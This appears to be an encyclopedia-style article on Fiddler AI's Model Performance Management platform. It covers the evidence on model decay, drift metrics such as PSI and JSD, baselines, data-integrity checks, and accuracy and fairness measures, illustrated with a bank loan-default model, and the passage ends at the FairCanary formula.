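# Fiddler AI's Model Performance Management platform and the market for machine-learning monitoring

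## What Model Performance Management is and why Fiddler said companies need it

In 2021 Fiddler AI, a software company in Palo Alto, California, gave the name Model Performance Management (MPM) to its system for tracking machine-learning models from training through everyday use. The software records a model's inputs and outputs, sends an alert when either looks wrong, and helps engineers find the cause so they can build a better version. Krishna Gade, Amit Paka and Manoj Cheenath founded the company in October 2018. They first sold explanations of what models do and later added monitoring. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler, which by then used other names for the category.

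### A model in use

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from past examples instead of following rules someone wrote. A bank, for example, might use one to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. For each old loan, the bank has features, which are input variables such as the applicant's income, existing debts and the sum borrowed, and a label, which is the true outcome, in this case whether the borrower defaulted. Training fits the model to these pairs so that it can take a new applicant's features and return a probability of default. The model is deployed, or "in production", once the bank uses that probability to help decide real applications. The training loans usually become the baseline, the reference data with which the bank compares new applications.

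Such a model can go wrong while every server runs normally. If a partner website starts sending monthly income where the model expects annual income, an applicant who earns $60,000 a year appears to earn $5,000. That is a valid number, so nothing crashes, but the model returns a meaningless score. The model can also go wrong when the data is correct. If interest rates rise, for example, people with the same income and debts may default more often than earlier applicants did. Engineers call this concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and true outcomes. Data drift is a change in the inputs or outputs themselves, such as a wave of younger applicants after an advertising campaign.

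The bank learns of its mistakes slowly. A common definition of default is falling 90 days behind on payments within 12 months of the loan. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) point out in *PDx* that a lender using this definition launches a model whose newest data are already a year old. After launch, if the model misjudges this January's applicants, the bank won't have the full count of defaults until next January. Much of MPM's appeal is the hope of an earlier warning.

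### From explanations to MPM

Gade had been an engineering manager at Facebook, where he led the team that built explainability tools for the News Feed. Explainability methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup* (Vanian, 2021) described how Fiddler's tool changed a loan model's inputs, such as salary, and recorded what the model then predicted.

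Fiddler described its original product as an "Explainable AI Engine" when it raised its Series A funding round, which SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs raises $10.2M to develop its artificial intelligence engine* (2019) dates to 24 September 2019. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Fiddler added detection of drift, outliers and bad data. At its October 2020 summit, it used the label "explainable monitoring", as in its *Explainable Monitoring for Successful Impact with AI Deployments*. Joshua Rubin, a scientist at the company, says in O'Reilly's *The AI Value Playbook* that the commercial reason for the change was that large customers turned out to need consistent operation and risk management more than explanations alone.

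The relaunch came on 17 June 2021, together with a $32 million Series B round. *Fiddler Raises $32 Million in Series B Funding* (2021), a press release from the lead investor, Insight Partners, gave three reasons for the timing: many models had trouble keeping up when the pandemic changed people's behaviour, bias scandals such as the one over the Apple Card had become public, and regulation was coming.

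Fiddler had used the term before that date, though probably not for long. Gade and Paka spoke at an Amazon Web Services event on 16 June, and Fiddler titled its account "Why Model Performance Management Is the Next Big Thing in AI". The phrase also appears in Fiddler's *apply() Conf 2021* (2021), a notice of a conference talk, and in an undated blog post, Fiddler's *Introducing ML Model Performance Management*. The post proposes MPM as a framework the company is still building, so it seems to predate the launch. But usage was not yet settled. On 1 June Paka was the guest on an MLOps Community podcast, *Model Performance Monitoring and Why You Need it Yesterday* (2021), whose title uses "monitoring" instead of "management".

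According to the launch post by Fiddler, the product consisted of:

- a code library with which a customer logs a model's inputs and outputs and uploads the model itself for explanation;
- monitoring that could take in tens of thousands of events per second and produce summary measures of data integrity, drift and fairness;
- explanations for models ranging from simple ones on tabular data to deep-learning models that mix several kinds of data;
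- analysis of a whole model or of one group of cases;
- installation on the customer's own machines or on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds;
- security and privacy features aimed at banks, healthcare companies and other large enterprises.

The post named Brex, 2K Games and Bigabid as customers. All this is the company's own account, and it includes no information on how often the software caught a failing model. Vanian reported at the time that IBM, Microsoft and Google sold similar tools and had more customers, and that Gade conceded it was often still hard to explain a model's predictions. A company that has removed race from its data for privacy, for instance, can hardly test whether its model works worse for people of colour.

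### The argument from ordinary software

*Model Performance Management with Explainable AI*, a short book by Farah and Paka that the technical publisher O'Reilly issued in November 2021, makes the fullest case for why companies need MPM. O'Reilly lists Gade as a third author. Its catalogue page names no sponsor, but two of the three authors founded Fiddler, which sells an MPM platform.

The opening chapter of O'Reilly's *Introduction to Model Performance Management and Explainability* begins its argument with conventional software. Software teams often need to know immediately when a release has a problem, and application performance management (APM) was developed to alert them. APM tools measure things like latency (how long a request takes) and queries per second. When a service slows down, the tool alerts the responsible team and helps them find the cause, which might be one failed machine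 in a cluster.

Fiddler argued that models need a counterpart to APM, which is MPM, because they are "data-centric". An engineer can test ordinary code against a fairly small set of possible inputs and outputs, but a model may use thousands of inputs, nobody wrote its rules, and its quality depends on the data it receives. Every part of the bank's system could pass its software tests while the default model approves the wrong people. Machine-learning teams have their own discipline for releasing models quickly, called MLOps, which includes testing before release. But Fiddler said MLOps doesn't show teams how their models behave once they are running, as APM does for software.

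The conclusion is reasonable, but the analogy is imperfect because latency is known within milliseconds, while the bank has to wait a year for the labels it needs to measure accuracy. The chapter acknowledges that true values are not always available in production and suggests watching a business result instead, such as how many marketing emails lead to a purchase. This doesn't help a lender much, because its business result is repayment, which is also the label. A monitor for loan models therefore has to rely on indirect signs, mainly shifts in the inputs and scores. Even if loan models should be monitored, those signs may not track real failures.

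### The feedback loop

Fiddler drew a second analogy, from control theory. A dishwasher is an open-loop system because it runs for its set time whether or not the plates are clean. Cruise control, which reads the car's speed and adjusts the throttle on hills, is a closed loop. Fiddler complained that most companies ran their models as open loops. MPM would close the loop in five stages, which would go as follows for the bank.

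1. **Training.** Engineers log the training and test loans. They look for features of poor quality and for groups of borrowers with too few or too many examples, either of which can bias the model.
2. **Validation.** A validator checks that the model works as intended and meets company standards and the law. The system stores the measured performance and the explanations, and compliance staff draw their reports from it.
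3. **Comparison.** Before replacing the old model (the "champion"), the bank runs the new one (the "challenger") on the same data, for example on the old model's log of past applications. A lender's log has a hole in it, since the applicants whom the old model refused never got a loan and so never got a label.
4. **Production monitoring.** The system tracks performance, drift, bias and error conditions, and sends alerts.
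5. **Improvement.** Engineers trace an alert to its cause. They repair the broken feed or retrain the model on newer loans, and the loop starts again.

MPM works alongside the software that trains a model and serves its predictions, without replacing it, and keeps copies of the models, data and measurements. Having these in one place helps engineers spot "skew", where a feature reaches the live model in a different form from the one it had in training, as with the monthly incomes above. It also means that when a customer complains about a refusal, a risk officer can reproduce that prediction with its explanation, which the O'Reilly chapter calls "prediction time travel".

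### The operational case

Krishnaram Kenthapadi, then Fiddler's chief scientist, pitched MPM to managers in a 2022 AIwire article, *Solving for ML Model Monitoring Challenges with Model Performance Management (MPM)*. The article combines four claims that are better considered separately, and it gives no measurements for any of them.

One reason Fiddler gave is that models decay, so an advertising model that works perfectly may need an update when the holiday season arrives. Another is that infrastructure monitors and home-made tools often miss the problem, because a model's performance depends on seasons, user behaviour and complicated upstream data. The point about infrastructure monitors is hard to dispute, since a latency chart cannot show that a score is wrong. But the point about home-made tools fits badly with Fiddler's own history, which includes a case where such tools worked. Fiddler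 describes how Facebook engineers, alerted to a drop in "likes", used two in-house systems to compare the last day with the week before and filter by country until they found the slice of data that had changed. The claim therefore applies mainly to companies that lack Facebook's engineers, which makes it narrower but still leaves a respectable market.

The remaining two claims concern liability. The first is that bias can lead to fines and damage a company's reputation. The second is that a bank must be able to tell a customer why it refused a loan, which Kenthapadi called "next to impossible" without monitoring. That is too strong, because a well-kept archive would store everything the bank needs to explain an old refusal, as MPM does. The bank needs the applicant's inputs, the exact version of the model and a method of explanation.

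### Do deployed models decay?

The claim about decay matters most, because a model whose performance never declined would need much less monitoring. It is also the one that independent researchers have tested. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, describes problems that degrade running models as common. That description doesn't specify how often the problems occur or how severe they are.

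The number that vendors like to quote is 91%. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They took 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, air travel and share prices, and tried four standard kinds of model on each: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. That makes 128 pairs. They then imitated deployment 20,000 times, training a model on one year of data up to a random date t₀ and testing it dT days later. Their measure was the relative error,

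E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 1 means the model is as good as new, and 2 means its squared error has doubled. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

There are several reasons not to apply that figure to the bank. The results came from simulations, and every task was to predict a quantity, such as a delay or the next day's closing price, whereas the bank predicts a yes or a no. Fifteen of the 32 datasets covered American airports and eleven covered shares, so the 128 pairs are far from independent trials. Vela and colleagues also do not say how much the error had to grow before a pair counted as degraded. On the other hand, they chose data without abrupt changes and models that started out well, so real deployments could fare worse.

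Fiddler's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* left out all of this and ended with an invitation to "Catch the 91% of models at risk". A later review of AI in pathology, *High Time for Pathology AI*, is more careful. It describes degradation as a potential risk that is neither universal nor inevitable, and says the 91% figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

In the same study, Vela and colleagues also found that some models stayed accurate for years although their data drifted, which weakens the case for drift alerts. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after performing well for a year, while a linear model with the same training and test data stayed accurate. They concluded that data drift alone can neither explain failures nor serve as the trigger for retraining. They recommended measuring the model's actual error as often as possible, but a lender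 has to wait to learn that error.

Studies of loans are closer to the running example. Most of them report AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Amed and colleagues left models unchanged through a simulated production period and saw AUC fall by 4% on American peer-to-peer loans, 7% on small-business loans and 16% on Indian two-wheeler loans. They were promoting their own retraining system, and their two-wheeler results are inconsistent (they report scores of 0.599 and 0.725 but a gain of 3.1%), so the 16% figure is the least reliable.

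*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. A model trained once, on loans made before 2010, averaged an AUC of 0.608 over the next nine years, while one retrained every year averaged 0.661. Part of that gap may come from the thin and unusual training data of 2007 to 2009 rather than the model's age. The manuscript also gives two different sets of thresholds for one of its policies, so its finer results need care. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) found a milder effect, with all three of its default models scoring somewhat lower on later loans and keeping the same ranking. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-based GRU and LSTM for Loan Default Early Prediction* (2025), models trained on 2018 loans predicted 2022 defaults clearly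 worse than models trained on 2019 loans, but performance did not decline linearly as the time between training and prediction grew.

Outside lending, models vary widely in how much they degrade. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt commercial models that predict sepsis, and one model's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Fraud detectors in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) lost 24% to 30% of their F1 score (a combined measure of how many frauds a model catches and how many of its alarms are real) over four successive periods, and retraining slowed the decline but didn't stop it. But in *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025), a risk-assessment model had the same average F1 of 0.87 whether or not it was retrained, with a slight dip at the end. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in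 machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model left without updates for six simulated years averaged an AUC of 0.875, slightly above its 0.860 in training, but its forecasts of the number of beds needed each day got much worse.

Nearly all of this is simulation on historical data. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to flag patients likely to be hospitalised or to die within 90 days. They recalculated its scores for more than five million veterans a year and found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018. But over the whole period to 2021, which included the start of the pandemic, the share of flagged patients who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. Overall accuracy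 and AUC stayed stable throughout, so a team that monitored only those two metrics would have missed the decline.

The share of flagged patients who had bad outcomes probably fell because bad outcomes became rarer, dropping from 3.76% to 2.97% of patients, while the model kept flagging roughly the riskiest tenth. That change alone would take the share from 18.3% to about 14.5%, almost exactly where it ended. The model sorted patients about as well as before, but there were fewer bad outcomes to find. A bank that refuses the riskiest tenth of its applicants would have the same problem after a good year for the economy, when more of the people it turned away would have repaid. Retraining the model would do little for those applicants, and the bank would have to move its cut-off to accept more of them.

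## Setting a baseline and checking for drift and bad data

While a lender waits for its labels, it can watch for shifts in the model's inputs and scores. Fiddler's software compares new applications with a baseline and separately checks each record for invalid values. Both checks depend on sample data that the customer supplies at the start, and a poor sample can lead to missed faults or false alarms.

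### From registration to the first chart

Under Fiddler's current documentation, the bank would set up its default model in this order.

1. The bank registers the model by uploading a sample of past loans and stating what each column is for. Fiddler's *Create a Project and Model* lists five roles: inputs, outputs (here the predicted probability of default), targets (the labels), metadata such as the branch, and custom features that Fiddler computes. The bank also names the columns that hold each application's ID and time. From the sample the software infers a schema, meaning the types, ranges and categories to expect, and Fiddler tells customers to review it by hand.
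2. The bank chooses a baseline.
3. It sends production records, either in batches or as the model scores them. Some of the defaults in Fiddler's *Publishing Production Data* can distort the charts. If the bank names no time column, Fiddler dates each record by its arrival, so January applications uploaded in March count as March. An accidental second upload counts twice, because customers have to ask Fiddler's support staff to turn on the removal of duplicates.
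4. Staff read the drift chart. When they pick a date, they see how far each feature has drifted and how much the model relies on it, and they can compare its distribution with the baseline.

Fiddler also deletes raw records 90 days after the customer sends them but keeps the standard measures it has already computed. According to Fiddler's *Updating Events*, customers add labels later by matching them to the IDs of earlier records. A bank whose labels take a year to arrive would therefore need to arrange a longer retention period.

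### A fixed or a moving baseline

Fiddler's *Creating a Baseline Dataset* advises most customers to sample the baseline from the training set, since the model learned from that data. This baseline is fixed, so the bank always measures change from the same starting point. That becomes a problem when the mix of applicants changes permanently. If the bank starts lending to students, for example, the drift score stays high every month even if the model handles them well, and staff learn to ignore the score.

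A rolling baseline moves forward with time, so the bank might compare each month with the one before. Fiddler recommends rolling baselines for seasonal or evolving data. A one-month window would still flag a December rush, though, because it compares December with November.

A rolling baseline adapts to faults in the data as well as to lasting changes. If the partner website starts sending monthly incomes in March, the drift score jumps that month and falls back in April, when the baseline is full of monthly incomes too, but the model is still scoring those applicants wrongly. A rolling baseline also hides slow change. If the share of low-income applicants rises by two percentage points a month, from 50% to 74% over a year, the bank never sees more than a two-point move, while a fixed baseline would show all 24 points. Fiddler allows several baselines for one model, so the bank can use both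 a rolling and a fixed one.

Fiddler builds a default baseline for a customer who doesn't choose one, using production records from 12 months before the model's registration to 3 months after it. If the customer has uploaded no records from before registration, the baseline covers only the model's first three months in Fiddler, so a data feed that was already broken on the first day looks normal. Fiddler also recalculates the baseline as new records arrive in that window, which can change drift values that staff have already seen.

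### Missing, mistyped and out-of-range values

Fiddler's *Data Integrity* distinguishes three kinds of violation, which in loan data might be:

- a missing value, such as a blank income;
- a value of the wrong type, such as the words "sixty thousand" in a numeric column;
- a value out of range, such as an applicant aged 217 or a loan purpose that is not on the list.

The software takes these rules from the sample, since writing them by hand for hundreds of features would be tedious. It records each column's type, its range if it is numeric, and every category that occurs. A value with the wrong type, outside the range, or in a new category counts as a violation, but Fiddler still processes the record that contains it.

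A sample that is too small makes the rules too strict. Fiddler's *Customizing Your Model Schema* gives the example of a column of predicted probabilities that runs from 0.01 to 0.99 in the sample. The software would flag a valid score of 0.995 until someone widened the range to 0 to 1. Similarly, if the bank uploads 200 loans and none is from Vermont, the software will flag every later applicant from Vermont as a violation.

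A faulty sample makes the rules too loose. If a clerk typed one income as $6,000,000 instead of $60,000, the software accepts any income up to $6 million. If the sample also includes a student who earned $4,000 in a year, the partner's monthly figure of $5,000 passes too. Some older systems write −999 for "unknown", which would make the minimum negative, but Fiddler lets customers declare such codes as missing values.

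The bank can correct a numeric range later. Fiddler's *Model Schema Editing* explains that the new range changes the drift scores for past data as well, but changes the violation counts only for new data, so the older part of the violation chart still follows the old range. For models with more than 10 million records, Fiddler offers these numeric edits only if the customer contacts support.

### Two drift scores

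Drift scores compare shares. The software sorts a feature's values into bins and works out what share of the baseline (pᵢ) and of the production data (qᵢ) falls into each bin i. Fiddler's *Data Drift* offers two scores, the population stability index (PSI) and the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD):

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

JSD = √( ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ) ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

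Suppose the bank sorts applicants into three income bands and, after an advertising campaign, attracts more of the well-paid.

| Income band | Baseline share | Production share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 × ln(0.70) = 0.054 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |

The contributions sum to a PSI of about 0.137. For JSD, the average shares are 0.425, 0.30 and 0.275. The baseline's divergence from these averages is 0.0176, and production's is 0.0165. The mean of the two is 0.0170, and its square root gives a JSD of about 0.130.

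The two results are close only by coincidence. For small shifts JSD is roughly √(PSI / 8), so a PSI of 0.02 corresponds to a JSD of 0.05, and a cut-off for one score doesn't work for the other. JSD also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms it cannot exceed 0.83, but Fiddler's *ML Metrics Reference* gives its range as 0 to 1, which fits base 2. On that scale the example comes to 0.157. A team that copies a JSD threshold should first check which base it assumes.

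Practitioners commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.2 as moderate change and anything above 0.2 as large change, so the bank's shift would count as moderate. These cut-offs are conventions and vary. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives 0.25 as the upper cut-off and argues that the right critical value depends on the number of records and bins.

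PSI becomes infinite when a bin is empty, such as when no high earners apply one week, because the formula then includes the logarithm of zero. Fiddler avoids this by adding one to every bin's count. With a baseline of 500, 300 and 200 loans and a week of 60, 40 and 0 applications, the corrected PSI is about 0.62. With ten times as many applications in the same proportions (600, 400 and 0), it is about 1.10. Both values are clearly high, but they differ only because of the correction.

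JSD doesn't have this problem, because the average share is zero only if both shares are. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends weighing the risk of false alarms from PSI, which one sparse bin can dominate, against JSD's lower sensitivity to shifts that a lender may want to catch.

### How bins and sample size change the score

If the bank merges its middle and high bands, the baseline shares become 0.50 and 0.50 and the production shares 0.35 and 0.65. PSI then falls from 0.137 to 0.093, which moves the result from "moderate change" to "little change" even though the applicants are the same.

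By default, Fiddler divides a numeric column into ten bins of equal width between the sample's minimum and maximum. With the mistyped income of $6,000,000, each bin is about $600,000 wide and nearly every applicant falls into the first. If incomes then switched from annual to monthly figures, they would all shrink to a twelfth, but PSI would stay near zero. A single typo in the sample can therefore keep both the range check and the drift check from catching the same fault. The bank can protect the drift check by setting its own bins, for example so that each holds a tenth of the baseline.

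Small samples produce drift out of nothing. When the population has not changed at all, PSI still averages roughly

(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/N),

where B is the number of bins, n the number of production records and N the number of baseline records. With ten bins and a large baseline, chance alone gives an average of about 0.18 for 50 applications and about 0.005 for 2,000.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often drift checks raise false alarms at different batch sizes, using a standard 14-feature dataset of people's jobs and earnings. Singh drew 30 daily batches from the reference data itself, so any alarm was false. With ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records per batch, on about 12 days with 150 and on fewer than 2 with 200. There were no alarms with 300 or more. A small lender with 50 applications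 a day would do better to check for drift weekly or monthly.

Singh then shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years to test which detectors would flag the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected up to 90% of the days with drift. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all features at once, detected almost none at its default settings. These comparisons need some caution because Singh reports that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables show identical counts with and without it.

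Even with well-chosen bins, PSI depends on the baseline. If the share of low-income applicants rises steadily from 50% to 74% over a year, a two-bin PSI never exceeds about 0.002 when each month is compared with the previous one, but it reaches 0.25 when the baseline is the start of the year.

### Text and images

Customer emails and scanned documents have no obvious bins. SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs upgrades its AI model monitoring platform* (2022) reported that Fiddler extended MPM to text, images and embeddings on 28 July 2022. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of content, with similar content getting similar numbers.

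Fiddler's solution was to use clusters as bins. The software groups the baseline embeddings by similarity, using k-means, a standard clustering method, and calculates the share of items in each group. It then assigns each production item to the nearest group and compares the shares. For a bank's customer emails, the groups might roughly match lost cards, late payments and new loans. A rise in late payments from 20% to 35% of emails would be scored in the same way as a change in the income bands. Fiddler's *Monitoring Natural Language Processing and Computer Vision Models, Part 1* argues that this method is more useful than measuring how far the average embedding has moved, because the average does not show how the content changed. The paper also argues that the method gives scores on the same scale as those for ordinary features.

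The method also works on several numeric columns together, so it can detect changes that single-feature scores miss. For example, large debts could move from high earners to low earners while the distributions of income and debt each stayed the same. PSI would be zero for both columns, but the clusters could show the change.

Fiddler's researchers tested the clustering method on text, using embeddings from large language models and from older techniques. They found that the general-purpose language-model embeddings were highly sensitive to drift compared with the others. They also drew on 18 months of running the method in Fiddler's product. Fiddler's *Monitoring Natural Language Processing and Computer Vision Models, Part 3* demonstrates the method with OpenAI embeddings and a public collection of newsgroup posts sorted by topic. Sensitivity to drift helps detect a change in topics, but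 it does not establish that a classifier has become less accurate.

In its current guide, *Vector Monitoring*, Fiddler suggests starting with three to eight clusters and warns that clustering may miss subtle concept drift. The number of clusters matters for the same reason as the number of income bands. With three broad clusters, a new kind of fraud email might land in the "late payments" cluster and barely change that cluster's share of the emails.

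### Does drift predict lost accuracy?

Fiddler calls data drift "a great proxy metric" for declining performance when labels are late, and gives lending as its example. But this proxy can raise false alarms and miss real declines. Suppose the bank's model uses only the income band and correctly learned that 10% of low earners, 5% of middle earners and 2% of high earners default. If the advertising campaign later brings in richer applicants, the data drifts even though the model's estimate for each band is still correct. If the applicants stay the same but interest rates rise and the default rates become 16%, 8% and 3%, the model's estimates are too low and the input data shows no drift.

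| Situation | PSI | Predicted defaults per 1,000 loans | Actual defaults per 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 0 | 69 | 69 |
| Richer applicants | 0.137 | 57 | 57 |
| Higher interest rates | 0 | 69 | 110 |

The campaign causes drift, but the predictions are still right. Higher interest rates cause concept drift. The bank has 41 more defaults than it planned for, but PSI stays at zero for both the inputs and the model's scores. In practice, higher rates would probably change some inputs too, but the bank cannot rely on that.

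Researchers have described harmless drift in other fields. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) shows how data can shift within each class while the old classifier stays valid, and warns that a detector that monitors only the inputs could trigger needless retraining. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) gives the example of data far from the model's decision boundary, on the correct side. For the bank, these would be applicants wealthy enough that the model would approve them whether they earned $300,000 or $400,000. Fiddler says elsewhere that drift can leave performance unaffected.

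Fiddler's charts partly allow for this by multiplying each feature's drift by its influence on the model, so that a large shift in a feature the model hardly uses ranks low. This helps staff decide where to look first, but it doesn't help in the interest-rate case, where no feature drifts.

In some experiments, drift did coincide with large losses in performance. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, a shift of 10% to 15% in the data raised the forecast error from 0.048 to 0.126, and a shift of more than 30% raised it to 0.217. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) tested models on programs unlike those in their training data. The accuracy of one model, which estimates the performance of generated code, fell from 84.5% to as low as 22.4%. Both results support watching for drift, but in each case the researchers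 chose the shift and then measured its effect. A bank has to use a drift score to infer a loss it cannot yet see, so it needs to know how often similar scores turn out to be harmless.

The evidence on that question is less favourable to Fiddler. Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate for years on drifting data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies of engineering practice for the view that drift and data-integrity measures correlate only weakly with lost performance. They add that the size of a violation is also a poor guide, because a model may lose little performance when a whole group of columns is missing but a lot when another feature is slightly out of date.

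Their own experiment shows part of why this is difficult. Using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service, they lowered the recorded listening activity in two ways. In the first, users really listened less. In the second, a simulated fault in joining two tables set activity to zero for a random half of the records, although those users' listening hadn't changed. The model's F1 score changed by an average of 0.12 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

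Leest and colleagues then tried to estimate the new F1 without labels. One method gives more weight to old, labelled users who resemble the current ones. Its error was 0.01 when behaviour had really changed, but 0.16 after the table fault, which is worse than assuming that nothing had happened. The other method pairs each new record with an old one and assumes that the outcomes have not changed. Its error was 0.05 after the table fault and 0.41 after the real change.

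The Leest team generally got better estimates by recording which steps in the data pipeline had failed and reproducing those faults on labelled data. Standard drift charts do not show which steps failed. The team simulated all the faults, and its main tests assumed that engineers had identified each one correctly, so the method's value in a working company is still unknown. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) summarises a comparison of three open-source drift tools in which NannyML was best at estimating how a shift affects accuracy and Evidently AI stood out for detecting drift in general. A buyer should therefore test a product on each task separately.

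If recorded incomes suddenly fall, the bank's staff should check the partner's feed before they retrain the model, because retraining on a mixture of annual and monthly incomes would build the error into the model.

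## Tracking accuracy and fairness, and acting on alerts

Once borrowers have repaid or defaulted, the bank can count the model's mistakes instead of inferring them from drift. To count them, it needs a cut-off, such as flagging every applicant whose predicted probability of default is above 20%.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose the bank tries out the model on 1,000 loans that it grants whatever the score. A year later it has these results.

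| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 40 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 910 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all loans that the model classified correctly: (40 + 910) / 1,000 = 95%. Recall is the share of defaults that it flagged: 40 / 60 = 67%. Precision is the share of flagged loans that defaulted: 40 / 70 = 57%.

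The model's 95% accuracy is only slightly better than the 94% it would reach by never flagging anyone. Fiddler's *Model Performance* warns that standard metrics can look too good when one outcome is rare. Recall and precision are more informative, but they change whenever the bank moves the cut-off. Fiddler also offers expected calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with actual default rates. If higher interest rates push up defaults in every income band, the model still ranks borrowers in the right order and its AUC barely changes, but its calibration error rises.

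The recall figure is based on only 60 defaults, so its standard error is about six percentage points. If the model catches 35 of the next 60 defaults, recall drops to 58%, which could easily be due to chance. Fiddler advises customers to check that a drop is statistically significant before they look for a cause.

### When labels are late or missing

In normal use the bank refuses the applicants its model flags, so only 930 of the 1,000 would get a label. Fiddler calculates accuracy only from records that have both a prediction and a label, so the chart would show 910 / 930 = 98%. Recall would be zero, since the model missed all 20 known defaults, and precision would be undefined. To get real figures, a lender has to grant a random sample of the loans its model would refuse and accept the losses.

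Labels that arrive gradually cause a different distortion. Suppose that after six months 24 of the 60 defaults have happened, and the model had flagged 16 of them. If the bank uploads only those 24 labels, every labelled loan is a default, so precision is 100%. If it marks the other 976 loans as repaid for now, precision is 16 / 70 = 23%. Neither number is comparable with the final 57%. The bank should compare loans of the same age, for example this January's loans at six months with last January's at six months.

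Before any labels arrive, the bank can watch the number of applications, the share it approves and the average predicted probability, along with drift and bad data. If approvals fall while the average prediction stays the same, someone has probably moved the cut-off. If the average prediction rises as approvals fall, the applicants, the data or the model has changed. The bank has to supply its approval decisions because the software does not infer them from scores, according to Fiddler's older guide *Performance*. Missed first payments give another early sign within weeks, although many borrowers who miss one never default.

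### Four measures of fairness

An accurate model can still treat one group of applicants worse than another, and Fiddler defines four measures to check for this. In their formulas, a "positive" is the favourable outcome, which for a lender is approval. In the table above, a positive is a default. A bank that reused its recall figure from the table would therefore compare the share of defaulters it caught in each group, when it needs to compare the share of good borrowers it approved.

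- **Disparate impact** divides the lower approval rate by the higher. If the bank approves 42% of one group and 60% of another, the ratio is 0.70, below the conventional minimum of 0.80 (the "four-fifths rule").
- **Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates. Here the gap is 18 percentage points.
- **Equal opportunity** compares the share of creditworthy applicants that the model approves in each group. For the 1,000 trial loans as a whole, that share is 910 / 940 = 97%.
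- **Group benefit** divides the number of people the model expects to repay by the number who do, again for each group. For the trial loans it is 930 / 940 = 0.99.

Fiddler says disparate impact is the only one of the four fairness metrics that US law recognizes. The 0.80 cut-off comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines, so a lender that uses it is applying a hiring convention to lending. The cut-off also doesn't adjust for sample size. With 50 applicants in each group, an 18-point gap would arise by chance about 7% of the time, but with 500 in each, it almost never would.

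The bank can calculate the first two measures on the day it decides. The other two need labels, which the bank never gets for refused applicants. The measures can also conflict, as Fiddler acknowledges. If 90% of one group and 70% of another would repay, a model that predicted every case correctly would satisfy equal opportunity but have a disparate impact ratio of 0.78. The bank has to decide which measure matters for its purpose before it sets an alert.

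### Unfairness in combined groups

Checking one attribute at a time can miss serious differences. Suppose equal numbers of men and women from groups A and B apply, with these approval rates.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Women | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The ratio is a perfect 1.00 for sex and for group taken separately, but between the worst and best combinations of the two it is 30 / 70 = 0.43. An earlier version of Fiddler's product, as the company described it when the feature was in preview, calculated each measure for every combination. For most measures, it displayed the lowest value divided by the highest.

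That summary becomes less reliable as the number of combinations grows. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 2,000 applicants spread evenly would give 50 in each. Even if every combination had a true approval rate of 50%, chance alone would typically put the lowest observed rate near 35% and the highest near 65%, a ratio of about 0.53. A bank that checks combined groups therefore needs longer time windows and should confirm any gap on new data.

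### FairCanary

Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2021), in *FairCanary*, proposed a way to monitor fairness continuously without labels. Ghosh and Shanbhag did most of the work while employed at Fiddler. Their measure, Quantile Demographic Disparity (QDD), compares the scores of two groups before anyone applies a cut-off. It ranks the people in each group by score, divides each group into the same number of equal-sized bins, and subtracts the averages bin by bin:

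QDD for bin b = average score of group 1 in bin b − average score of group 2 in bin b

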